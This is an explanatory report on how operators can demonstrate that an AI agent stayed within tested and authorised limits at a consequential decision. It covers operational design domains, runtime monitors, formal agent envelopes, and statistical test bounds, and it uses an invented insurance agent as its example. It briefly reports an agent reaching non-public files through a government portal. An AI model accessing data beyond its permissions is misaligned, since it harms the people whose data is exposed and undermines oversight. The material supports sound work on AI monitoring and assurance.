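# Demonstrating that an AI system was operating within validated limits at the moment of a consequential decision

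## What has to be shown, and about what

Organisations use AI systems to approve payments, read medical scans, steer vehicles and operate computers. Before deploying such a system, an organisation usually tests it on a range of cases and accepts it for that range. The system's validated limits are the conditions and actions for which the organisation has tested and accepted it. If a decision later causes a loss or a complaint, a regulator, a court or the person who lost out may ask for proof that the system was within those limits at the time. The request goes to the operator, the organisation that runs the system and answers for its decisions. Often a second organisation, the provider, built the AI model at the system's core or serves it over the internet, so the operator has to provide this proof for a system it can only partly inspect.

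Aviation has long had a simpler version of this problem. An aircraft type has a flight envelope, the region of allowable combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed relative to the speed of sound) in which the aircraft must work properly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses the flight envelope as its worked example. With readings of altitude and Mach number, an investigator can tell whether an aircraft was inside its envelope at a given moment. Nobody has an equivalent pair of readings for an AI system that handles correspondence and spends money.

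A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. The agent is allowed to pay household claims of up to $5,000. Before releasing it, the insurer ran it on 3,000 test claims, and it made no wrongful payments. After release, the agent receives a disputed household claim for $4,800, writes to a repairer for evidence, and then pays the claim. The type and amount of the claim were within what the agent was allowed to pay, but it had not written to a repairer in any of the tests, so it is unclear whether it was operating within its validated limits when it paid.

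### The system that acts

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Its weights are numbers, adjusted during training, that largely determine how it turns an input into an output. An AI system is one or more models combined with other components for practical use. The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes its statement that models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own.

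*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model inside software (a "harness" and a "scaffold") that gives the model access to tools and lets it work in several steps, try different strategies and adapt to the results. The agent's fifth step therefore depends on the results of the first four.

The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes a system's behaviour: instructions, tools, permissions, memory, the sampling settings that control how random the choice of words is, and the surrounding software, or scaffold. It can substantially affect performance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on the same general-assistant tasks, such as browsing the web and reading files, in three different scaffolds. For one model, Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy on the harder tasks differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst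 scaffolds, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. The worst scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the gap should be attributed to the configuration as a whole.

Those scores measured competence, and the results for safety are more mixed. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, with the models answering either directly or through one of three scaffolds. On average, two of the scaffolds hardly changed measured safety. The third, which splits a question into parts and sends them to separate calls of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, but the effect varied by model. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Splitting the questions also removed the multiple-choice options from most of the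 parts, so some of these changes may be due to the altered questions rather than to any change in the models' behavior. Gringras concludes that safety needs to be tested in each specific configuration.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect such differences. Inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers assumes that behaviour stays the same when the inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing all change. So "the system that the insurer tested" has to mean one model in one configuration. If someone rewrote the agent's instructions after the tests, the 3,000 results describe a similar but different system.

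### The limits it acts within

The best-known way of stating limits comes from automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering standard SAE J3016, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to function. The restrictions can concern weather, geography, time of day or road features. Standardland's dictionary entry *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only in a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Under the guidance in the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

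An operational design domain (ODD) differs from validated limits in two ways. It records what the designers intended, which may be more than testing covered. It is also mostly a list of operating conditions. That is enough for a car, which can do little besides steer, brake and accelerate. An agent with an email account can take many more kinds of action, so its limits have to cover actions as well as conditions.

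A statement of limits can also omit a relevant parameter. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that fall inside a domain as written but would fall outside it if one more parameter were included. The insurer described its limits by claim type and amount. The disputed $4,800 claim met those limits, but if a dispute changes how the agent behaves, the claim would have fallen outside limits that accounted for disputes.

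Unfamiliar cases are also called "out-of-distribution", but people use the term to mean different things. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the classical definition, in which test data are out-of-distribution when the joint distribution of inputs X and correct outputs Y differs from that of the training data (P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y)). This assumes one training set that somebody can examine. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that large models learn in stages, first from a huge general corpus, then from examples of instructions and responses, then from further data such as human preferences. They call an input out-of-distribution for a given stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability falls below a set threshold. The same input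 can therefore be out-of-distribution for one stage but not for another, and providers often do not disclose the first corpus.

The operator's own tests are separate from the data used in every training stage. A polite letter asking a tradesman for evidence is probably not unusual in a language model's training data, but the insurer's 3,000 tests include no such letter. Each use of "out-of-distribution" should therefore specify whether it refers to the training data or the tests. A claim about validated limits depends on the tests.

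### The claim in five parts

A trace is the ordered record of what a system received, produced and did. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) formally define when a trace stays within limits. Their "Agent Operational Envelope" has five components: the actions the agent may take, the subject areas in which it may reason, safety properties that must always hold, regulatory rules, and a level of autonomy. They write a trace as an alternating series of situations and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The trace complies only if, at every step, the action is permitted, the situation falls within the subject areas, and every safety property and rule holds. A trace with a violation at an earlier step therefore fails even if its last step meets all these conditions.

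That definition tests a trace against limits that somebody has already set. It takes for granted that the limits rest on tests, that the trace came from the tested agent and that the trace is honest. Tuan and Sanyal deal with the second of these separately, through a certificate that ties test evidence to a specific version of an agent. With the assumptions written out, the operator's claim has five parts:

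1. The operator had stated the limits, and had tested the system within them, before the decision.
2. The system that acted was the one the operator had tested, in its model and in its configuration.
3. The situation lay inside the limits.
4. The action lay inside the limits, and so did each step on the way to it.
5. Other people have good reason to trust the record of all this.

All five must hold together, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a perfect log of an action does not make up for a failure to test it. The second part is more than a formality because an agent can change without anyone modifying it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors with Casper, Mindermann and Galeev as lead writers, warns that an agent which retains information across sessions may no longer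 behave as it did when its operator approved it.

In the insurance case, the letter to the repairer puts the fourth part in doubt, and the third depends on whether any of the 3,000 test claims were disputed. The insurer could also fail because it lacks evidence, since an operator may be unable to show that its agent stayed within its limits even if it did.

### Correct, authorised, explained

People who ask whether a system was within its limits often want to know something else, usually whether the decision was right. Suppose the insurer's agent receives a $900 claim for a burst pipe, a kind common in its tests. It misreads the date of the damage and pays for a leak that began before the policy did. The agent was within its limits but still made the wrong decision, because a system that tested well can still make occasional errors. If the daylight-only vehicle carries its passengers home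 safely after dark, it has operated outside its limits without doing harm. When a system is within its limits, its test results apply to the decision. Outside them, a good outcome may have been luck, and the operator has no measurements of how likely it was.

Correctness is also much harder to check by machine. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a software layer that decides whether an agent's action may proceed. According to the paper, the layer can establish whether the required evidence is present, where it came from, and whether it agrees with the recorded facts. It cannot establish whether a properly supported assessment is correct in substance, and it refers that question to a person.

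Authority depends on who gave permission. Tuan and Sanyal combine it with testing when they define their envelope as the space in which an agent is "authorized and validated" to operate, but an agent can have either without the other. The insurer's rule allowed a payment of $4,800, but no test covered how the agent arrived at it. Conversely, suppose the insurer cuts the agent's authority to $2,000 to save cash, and the next day the agent pays a routine claim of $3,000. The tests still cover that payment, but the agent no longer has permission to make it. Access to a tool doesn't establish authority either. In one of Bhadane and colleagues' examples, a junior underwriter is able to approve a commercial policy with $8.2 million of insured value, although the rules reserve that decision for a senior colleague.

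An explanation gives the reasons for a decision, and an operator can lack one and still show that the system was within its validated limits. A hospital may be unable to say why an image classifier marked a scan as suspicious, but still be able to show that it had tested the classifier on that scanner, patient group and type of finding. Conversely, the insurer might have a trace that records a sensible reason for writing to the repairer, but no test of what the agent does after it writes.

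Explanations also need more evidence than people expect. *EnvOS* (2026) describes a system for auditing agents that operate computers. The system makes separate log entries for a server sending a page and for the page's content reaching the model. The paper cautions that neither entry shows that the agent understood or used the information.

### Why the evidence has to exist already

The claim is about a particular moment, and for an agent someone has to specify which one. Bhadane and colleagues give an example similar to the invented one. An agent approves a $4,800 claim under a rule that lets it approve anything below $5,000. Before the money goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which needs senior approval, so the agent's approval is out of date by the time of payment. They propose storing the facts on which each approval rested and checking them again immediately before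 payment. *EnvOS* likewise uses the state of the application when the agent commits the consequential action as its reference point. An operator therefore needs evidence of conditions at that point, not only at approval.

Months later, the insurer will still have its rulebook, its test report and the bank's record of the payment. Other evidence, such as the permissions in force that day, the text that reached the model and the contents of the agent's memory, survives only if software captured it at the time. The model's identity can also be lost. Starace could tie most of the models in the GAIA experiment to a fixed version, but could identify Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview only by its preview name. If a provider changes which model a name refers to, a log that holds only the name no longer identifies the model.

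A 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine makes the same point about access rights. A policy of giving each agent only the access it needs does not prove that a particular agent had only that access when an incident occurred. The piece recommends taking one consequential action from the previous week and trying to account for it from existing records. An organisation may have to account for an action much later than that. The piece recounts how an OpenAI agent reached non-public files through an Australian government portal on June 18, and how Services Australia, the agency concerned, received notice 84 days later, on September 10. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would by then have had no logs left from June 18.

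The insurer in the invented case could ask the repairer for a copy of the agent's letter, but nobody outside the company holds a copy of the instructions, permissions and memory the agent had when it wrote the letter.

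## How the limits are written down

The insurer's limits are written as "household claims of up to $5,000." That wording leaves unclear whether the $5,000 applies to each payment or to the claim's total, and whether a garden shed counts as household. A limit is checkable if two people with the same record would independently reach the same answer. Engineers in driving and aviation have spent years writing limits that meet this standard, and the people now writing them for agents borrow from both fields.

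### Conditions for cars and aircraft

A driving ODD starts from a taxonomy, a hierarchical list of the conditions that can vary on a road. The standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets requirements for this list and for the format in which developers write a definition from it. The definition for a driverless taxi might allow it to drive on city streets with speed limits of up to 50 km/h, in no more than light rain, within one named town. *OpenODD* (2025), a data standard from the vehicle-industry body ASAM, lets developers write such conditions as separate inclusion or exclusion rules in files that both people and software can read.

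Software can't apply a limit written only as "light rain". ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* lists "measurable and verifiable" among the requirements for the OpenODD format, so someone has to define the phrase by measurements. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues quote a rule that classes rain as light when the droplet size and the rate of rainfall are both below set figures.

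Testers then turn the domain into scenarios, such as a night drive in the rain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation, so the test cases have to cover the essential scenarios in the original design.

Kaakai and colleagues contrast this scenario-based approach with their own "data-centric" approach for aviation. They describe a domain by its parameters, the range of values each may take and, where it matters, the distribution of those values (how often each occurs over a given period). The parameters cover the surroundings, such as air temperature, the aircraft's own state, such as altitude or pitch, and the health of the system, such as whether it must still work after a sensor fails. They start from data because a learned component gets its behaviour from data, so the limits have to determine what data the developers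 collect.

In one example, a component used during take-off has limits of Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The model inside the component has a narrower altitude range that starts at sea level, because there is too little data on take-offs below it. The rest of the component must therefore keep inputs from those take-offs from reaching the model.

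The difference from driving is partly one of emphasis, since driving ODDs contain ranges too, but it matters to an investigator. An investigator can quickly check whether a logged altitude and speed fall within two ranges, but needs judgement to match a confused situation at a junction to one of a set of described scenarios.

Ranges also have the weakness of treating each parameter separately. The take-off ranges of Kaakai and colleagues permit Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, which would mean a stationary aircraft at an altitude where no runway exists. Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) consider it almost impossible for experts to write down the interactions between parameters in advance (*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, 2026). They give the example of a landing speed that depends on the weather and visibility.

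They propose to derive the region from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition gets a function αᵢ(x) that equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The method combines these into one score:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded conditions each contribute 0.5, the score is 0.75. A new condition x counts as inside the region when its score reaches a set threshold. If a condition known to lie outside scores too high, the method narrows the functions responsible until the score is low enough. The region then follows the data much more closely than a box of ranges would. It still depends on which parameters someone chose to record, and it shows where data existed, not whether the system performed well there.

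### From a model to a monitor

Torens and colleagues, at the DLR and Clausthal University of Technology, worked out how to turn written limits into a running check. One of their two examples is a drone whose camera feeds a model that detects people on a landing pad. They limited altitude to 20 to 50 metres, speed to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll to 10 degrees either way, because they had recorded the training data under those conditions. Outside the altitude range, people would look too small or too large in the picture. Since these limits describe the training data, an operator would still need to test the model across the same ranges before calling the limits validated.

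The work begins with a domain model, a tree of everything relevant to the flight (weather, light, buildings, other aircraft, the drone itself) with properties and permitted ranges for each. The full tree covers the conditions in which the aircraft can operate, and the engineer selects narrower ranges within it as the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component. A tool exports the selection as a text file, in which altitude, for example, has a lower bound of 20, an upper bound of 50, and warning bounds at 25 and 45.

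Next, a script translates the file into RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. The script declares an input for each quantity and writes a trigger for each bound. A trigger is a condition that counts as a violation whenever it is true, such as `alt > 230.0`.

In the published example, the bounds of 20 and 50 become 200 and 230 because the drone's log gives altitude in millimetres above sea level. An engineer has to convert the unit and add an offset for the height of the ground. The engineer also has to match the names by hand, because the model's `Altitude_m` is called `alt` in the log. A mistake in any of these steps would make the check wrong even if the written limits were correct. Kaakai and colleagues describe a case in which bad scaling turns 20,000 feet, which is outside their take-off limits, into 2,000 feet, which is inside them, and the model responds for the wrong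 height.

Torens and colleagues ran the finished monitor on logs from real drone flights, where it reported an altitude violation. They then ran it on logs from a simulated airliner that they had deliberately taken outside its limits. RTLola can also run on board, and they eventually aim to supervise the ODD in flight.

### Actions, rules and authority

Limits that cover actions must also state whose rules apply. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) extends the ODD to include legitimacy as well as physical feasibility. Its example is a robot that could get through a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from entering at certain hours. If it enters during those hours, the guarantees that depend on the domain no longer hold, however well it can steer.

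The envelope of Tuan and Sanyal, with its five components, goes furthest towards a complete list for office work. They fill it in for an agent that looks for money laundering at a financial firm:

- Permissions (Π): the agent may flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of official report and escalate a case. It may not approve loans or execute trades.
- Subject scope (Σ): anti-money-laundering law, customer identity checks and sanctions.
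- Safety properties (Φ): it never discloses a suspicious-activity report to the person concerned, and always verifies identity before account access.
- Governance rules (Γ): named US regulations and official guidance.
- Autonomy level (Λ): level 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, at which it acts alone within its bounds and escalates when its confidence is too low.

In symbols, with situation sᵢ and action aᵢ at step i, a trace complies only if every step satisfies:

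aᵢ ∈ Π, domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ, φ(sᵢ) for every φ in Φ, and γ(sᵢ, aᵢ) for every γ in Γ

The fifth component, the autonomy level, does not appear in the rule. At level 0, a person must approve every action before the agent takes it. Yet an agent at that level could file a report without asking anyone and still produce a compliant trace, unless another rule required approval. An operator who wants to rely on this definition should add a test for approval at each step.

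The order of steps needs care as well. Nobody can judge "verify identity before account access" from a single situation unless that situation includes a note that the verification has taken place. For statements about sequences, Tuan and Sanyal turn to temporal logic, a notation in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually":

□(amount > 10000 ⇒ ◇ file_ctr)

One rule requires the agent to eventually file a currency transaction report whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000. Because the rule sets no deadline, a record that ends on Friday without a report can't show a violation, since the agent may still file on Monday. A proposed monitor returns "inconclusive" for cases it cannot yet decide. If the rule included a deadline, the monitor could decide each case once the deadline had passed.

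In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) state what would disprove the claim made about each part of an agent's operating boundary. The boundary consists of an autonomy tier, an operational design domain (ODD), classes of permitted and prohibited action, and the controls that contain the agent. The claim about autonomy fails if the approval logs show people accepting everything by reflex. The claim about actions fails if the agent's access rights extend beyond the permitted classes. The claim about controls fails if a documented control is missing from the running system. They also want each claim to have an expiry date and a list of changes that void it, so that an investigator could tell from the document whether the limits were still in force on the day of the decision.

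Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, approach the problem from the side of authority. Their delegation envelope is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A is the set of available actions. The four conditions are that the action fits the task (σ), rests on admissible evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π) and falls within the agent's authority (ι). For an agent that rebooks business travel, the authority condition is code that checks that the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. The evidence condition requires airline availability data less than 15 minutes old. The agent has to ask when an action is at the boundary, and escalate or do nothing when it is outside.

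Software often can't establish such conditions with certainty, because it infers them from letters, documents or the judgement of a model. For these cases they define a probabilistic envelope, which admits an action only if

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

given what the system knows at the time. R(a) is the severity of the action, and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. (This α has nothing to do with the score for flight conditions above.)

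Suppose the insurer sets the threshold at 0.90 for a letter and 0.99 for a payment, and the system assigns each of the four conditions a probability of 0.98. The probability that all four hold is between 0.92 and 0.98, depending on how the conditions are related. The letter may go out, but the payment has to wait for a person.

This is a sensible way to write limits, but it depends on accurate estimates. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Armesto and Kolb warn that measures of what remains unsettled in a task can be badly calibrated. If the agent's own model supplies the probabilities, an overconfident model widens the agent's limits. Anyone checking the decision later would also need the estimate and the threshold that applied at the time.

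Limits can also cover whole sequences of steps, because an institution may permit each step but prohibit the combination. For example, a clerk may be allowed to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. Similarly, an insurer may allow its agent to make one payment of $3,000 on a claim, but not two.

### The insurer's limits, line by line

Written out for checking, the limits of the invented insurance agent might look like this.

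| Limit | What software can compare | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is a household policy | Policy type in the insurer's database | Software |
| Payments on the claim total no more than $5,000 | Past payments plus the proposed one | Software |
| The agent uses only three tools: claim file, messages to the claimant, payment | The tool and recipient in each call | Software |
| The claimant confirms the bank details before payment | The times of the two events | Software |
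| The damage happened while the policy was in force | Policy dates and the date of damage | Software, if the date of damage is right |
| Nobody disputes the claim | A "disputed" flag, if staff set one | Software or a person |
| The file holds adequate evidence of loss | Nothing directly | A person, or a model acting as judge |

The third line would have settled the question about the $4,800 claim, because under it the agent left its limits when it wrote to the repairer, before it paid anything. The fifth line is less reliable, since a check can pass if the agent has misread the facts. In the earlier case of the $900 burst pipe, the agent misread the date of the damage, and software that compared that date with the policy would have found no problem.

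In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University sorted the 126 rules in three benchmarks, which cover customer service, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the rules, or 74%. For 88 of those, simple measures were enough, such as checking that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The share that code could enforce ranged from 17 of 18 rules for the car to 34 of 57 for medical records. The researchers had a language model generate the medical rules, so that figure may not apply to a real hospital's rules.

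The rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, made-up information, the order in which an agent asks for details in conversation, and common sense. One of them forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it", which leaves open what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that software can easily check, which blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The tool would then stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

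The insurer could treat "adequate evidence of loss" the same way, for example by requiring a dated photograph and a repair invoice within 10% of the amount claimed. Software can check this new rule, but it differs from the original because it rejects an honest claimant who took no photograph and lets through a forged invoice. A reasonable compromise is to keep both rules, with software checking that the documents exist and a person judging whether they are adequate, at least for larger claims. The record should then show who made that judgement and when.

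### Where written limits fail

Checkable limits can still leave out a relevant parameter, which is the problem behind what Kaakai and colleagues call "novelty" data. Their flight envelope leaves out air temperature, so it works only when the air is about as warm as it was when the developers collected the data. In warmer air, the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model then receives a reading that looks ordinary and gives a response suited to other conditions, even though both values stay within their limits.

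They warn that monitoring may not detect such cases, because if the system could have recognised them, the designers would have included the relevant feature in the limits. This is a little too pessimistic. Aircraft constantly measure temperature, for example, but a designer can still forget to set a limit for it. A monitor built from the written limits would miss such cases, but an investigator could find them later if the log included temperature. Operators therefore have good reason to record more than their limits mention. The insurer, for instance, could log whether a claim was disputed even before anyone thought to make that a limit.

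Tuan and Sanyal report running an agent at a Vietnamese bank to screen new customers against a sanctions list, without letting it act on the results. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Someone listing limits by customer type and country would be unlikely to think of accents. Tuan and Sanyal's method derives both the limits and the test scenarios from one formal description of the industry and its regulations. They concede that a regulation missing from the description creates "a systematic blind spot". The limits and the tests would both lack that regulation, so passing every test would not reveal the gap. Somebody has to compare the list of limits with an independent source, such as past complaints or the statutes themselves.

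Other limits depend on relevant conditions that nobody can measure while the system is operating. A developer can write "no cobblestones" into a domain, but Torens and colleagues doubt that a sensor could easily tell cobblestone from concrete. They have similar doubts about cloudiness and "urban environment", and even a measurable condition becomes unknown when its sensor fails. They conclude that an aircraft can't safely use the learned component if it can't determine the condition. An agent's limits need an equivalent rule for missing information. For example, an insurer must decide in advance whether the agent may treat a claim as undisputed when the "disputed" field is empty. Without that rule, if the agent pays the claim, nobody can tell afterwards whether the payment was within the limits.

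Broad limits fail differently, because a system can hardly leave them. A limit of "household claims up to $5,000" covers a $4,900 jewellery theft even if nearly all the test claims were for small leaks. Vague wording has a similar effect. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. They found that 61% gave the agent no explicit rules and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the term. Five benchmarks had checkable rules for an agent's work as a whole, and all five tested agents with a narrow job and a limited set of tools.

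Narrow limits are harder to write for the platforms on which large firms now build their agents. Hsu and colleagues cite one at the payments company Stripe that connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. They write that a single profile for a whole platform would be "too broad to bind anything". Instead, they propose a separate profile for each agent and a ceiling for the platform, consisting of a maximum level of autonomy and a set of actions that software makes unavailable to every agent on it. If one agent exceeded the ceiling, that would disprove the claim made for the platform. An agent could stay below the ceiling and still do its own job badly, so the operator also needs that agent's own limits and the tests behind them.

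## What testing establishes about a single decision

The insurer ran its agent on 3,000 test claims and found no wrongful payments. An agent that wrongly pays one claim in 2,000 could have produced the same result by luck. Statisticians can calculate how likely such luck is, and therefore how high the agent's failure rate could plausibly be. That rate is harder to interpret for a single payment.

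### What a clean test shows

Suppose the agent pays each claim wrongly with probability p, and the tests are independent of one another. It then gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of one in 2,000, it would pass all 3,000 tests about 22% of the time, so the clean result is weak evidence against that rate. At one in 1,000, it would pass only 5% of the time. By convention, statisticians stop there and call 0.1% the 95% upper bound, because any higher rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The same calculation works for any number of tests:

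(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) quotes a general form of the bound that allows for failures. One wrongful payment among the 3,000 would have raised the insurer's bound to about 0.16%.

The calculation is valid only if the 3,000 tests are independent and the scorers notice every wrongful payment. If staff made the test claims by changing names and dates in 100 real files, the number of independent tests is closer to 100, and the bound is about 3%. If the scorers notice only half of all wrongful payments, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

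Even a sound bound on the failure rate applies only to claims in general. An insurer that pays 50,000 claims a year at a failure rate of 0.1% makes 50 wrongful payments, and the test results can't identify them. The payments that people later contest also aren't a random sample. If auditors contest 100 payments, including all 50 wrongful ones, half of the contested payments are wrong, although the agent's failure rate is still 0.1%. The insurer therefore can't defend a contested payment by arguing that it had only a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

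### Which tests count

If only 60 of the 3,000 test claims resembled the disputed $4,800 claim, the bound for claims of that kind is 3/60, or about 5%. That is fifty times the bound for household claims as a whole. Other ways of describing the claim give other bounds (the number in the third row is invented, like the rest of the example):

| Comparison class | Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failures |
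|---|---|---|
| Household claims up to $5,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Disputed claims | 60 | 5% |
| Disputed claims over $4,000 | 12 | 22% |
| Claims on which the agent wrote to a repairer | 0 | None |

All four rows are correct. The higher bounds show only that the insurer has too few tests to rule out the agent doing worse on disputed claims. The insurer will cite the first row and the person who lost out will cite the last, and the court's choice between them will largely decide the case. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which row to apply the reference-class problem, and calculation can't solve it.

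In practice the operator usually decides how to group the test results, because it designs the tests. After a loss, both sides have an incentive to redraw the groups. Any claim is unique if described in enough detail, so a critic can always define a group narrow enough to contain no tests, and the operator can always define a wider one that contains thousands. It is better to fix the groups before deployment, have someone other than the operator review them, and require a reason for any later change. The reason should explain how the feature that defines a new group affects the agent's behaviour. For example, a dispute could justify a separate group because it changes the correspondence the agent reads, but the first letter of the claimant's surname presumably makes no difference.

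Measurement can settle some of these arguments. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a model that checks photographs of welds for the carmaker Renault. Tests on altered images showed that the model's score dropped sharply once a picture was too dark or too bright, and those results determined the brightness limits. The insurer could similarly run each test claim twice, with and without a dispute. If the agent did equally well on both sets, the insurer would have a reason to count all 3,000 tests. If the agent did worse on the disputed set, the narrower class would be the right one.

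Fixed groups need many more tests. To reach a bound of 0.1% in each of ten groups, the insurer needs 3,000 clean tests per group, or 30,000 in all. Even then, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong can reach 40%. To have 95% confidence that all ten are correct, the insurer needs 99.5% confidence in each, which changes the bound from 3/n to about 5.3/n and raises the total to 53,000 tests.

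### A guarantee that holds on average

The 3/n bound describes a system as it stands. Conformal prediction works the other way round: the user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method widens the model's answers until they meet it. Suppose the insurer has a model that predicts repair costs, and lets the agent pay alone only when the whole predicted range lies below $5,000. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, set out the common "split" version, which has four steps:

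1. Fit the model on one part of the past claims.
2. On the n remaining claims, measure how far each prediction μ(Xᵢ) was from the true cost Yᵢ, which gives the errors Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − μ(Xᵢ)|.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. Call it q.
4. For a new claim X, report the range C(X) from μ(X) − q to μ(X) + q.

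With 99 remaining claims and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is $600, a predicted cost of $2,000 becomes a range from $1,400 to $2,600. The new claim's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, so at least 90% of the time it is no larger than q. In symbols:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

This holds however bad the model is, since a bad model merely produces wide ranges. But it is an average guarantee, a promise about many cases together and not about each case singly. The ranges could contain the true cost for 95% of ordinary claims, which make up nine tenths of the total, and for only 45% of the rest:

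0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

If the remaining tenth were the disputed claims, the insurer could truthfully cite a 90% guarantee for a range that is wrong more often than right on claims like the one at issue. Barber and colleagues give a medical example: a doctor's predictions can be 95% accurate overall and always wrong for patients under 25, if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total.

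An average guarantee still limits how many inputs can have low coverage, the probability that the range contains the true value. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves that for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. For a 90% guarantee (α = 0.1) and δ = 0.2, at least four fifths of claims have coverage of at least 50%. If more than a fifth had lower coverage, their errors alone would exceed the permitted 10%. For δ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of zero, so the ranges could fail on every claim in the worst tenth.

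An operator can get a stronger guarantee by measuring how much coverage varies between inputs. On four public datasets, with a 95% target, Colombo estimated variances between 0.007 and 0.015. A variance of 0.01 would mean that at least nine tenths of inputs have coverage of 65% or more, whereas the average alone guarantees only 50%. Estimating the variance requires similar cases, so it is difficult for kinds of claim that rarely appear in the data.

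### Why no method covers every case

A guarantee for each individual claim would be far more useful in a dispute, but Vovk proved that no method can usefully provide one without assumptions about how the data arise. Suppose a method promises coverage of at least 1 − ε for practically every individual input, whatever the distribution of the data. For almost any input that has no chance of recurring exactly, the range it reports must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − ε. If the method instead chooses between fixed answers, each answer must appear in the reported set with probability at least 1 − ε. At 90% coverage, a method choosing between "pay" and "refuse" would have to return both answers at least 80% of the time.

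The past claims contain no copy of the new one, so without further assumptions, nobody can rule out a sudden jump in outcomes at exactly that claim. Inputs that recur are an exception. If the same standard form arrived thousands of times with identical entries, the insurer could calibrate on those copies alone.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could keep the weaker promise of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. One crude way is to run the ordinary method at 99.5%. Errors then affect at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fell in one group of a tenth, the error rate there would be 5%. This makes the ranges much wider, but the paper's main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better. To protect against whatever comparison class a critic picks afterwards, the insurer therefore needs ranges about as wide as a far stricter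 guarantee for everybody would require.

Assumptions and restrictions restore part of what the theorem rules out:

- Groups fixed in advance. Vovk describes a version that calibrates each category on its own cases, and so keeps the promised error rate within each. The motivation is a method that errs for 10% of men and no women, and whose users would call its error rate 5%.
- Groups of similar cases. Barber and colleagues can guarantee coverage for everyone within a certain distance of a given patient. The ranges stay reasonably narrow only if a few measurements describe each patient and there are many patients.
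- Smoothness. If similar inputs have similar outcomes, some methods approach the promised coverage for each input as the data grow, according to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020). With any finite amount of data, the promise is only approximate.
- A known formula. If outcomes follow a straight line plus random noise of a known shape, exact statements about individual cases are possible.

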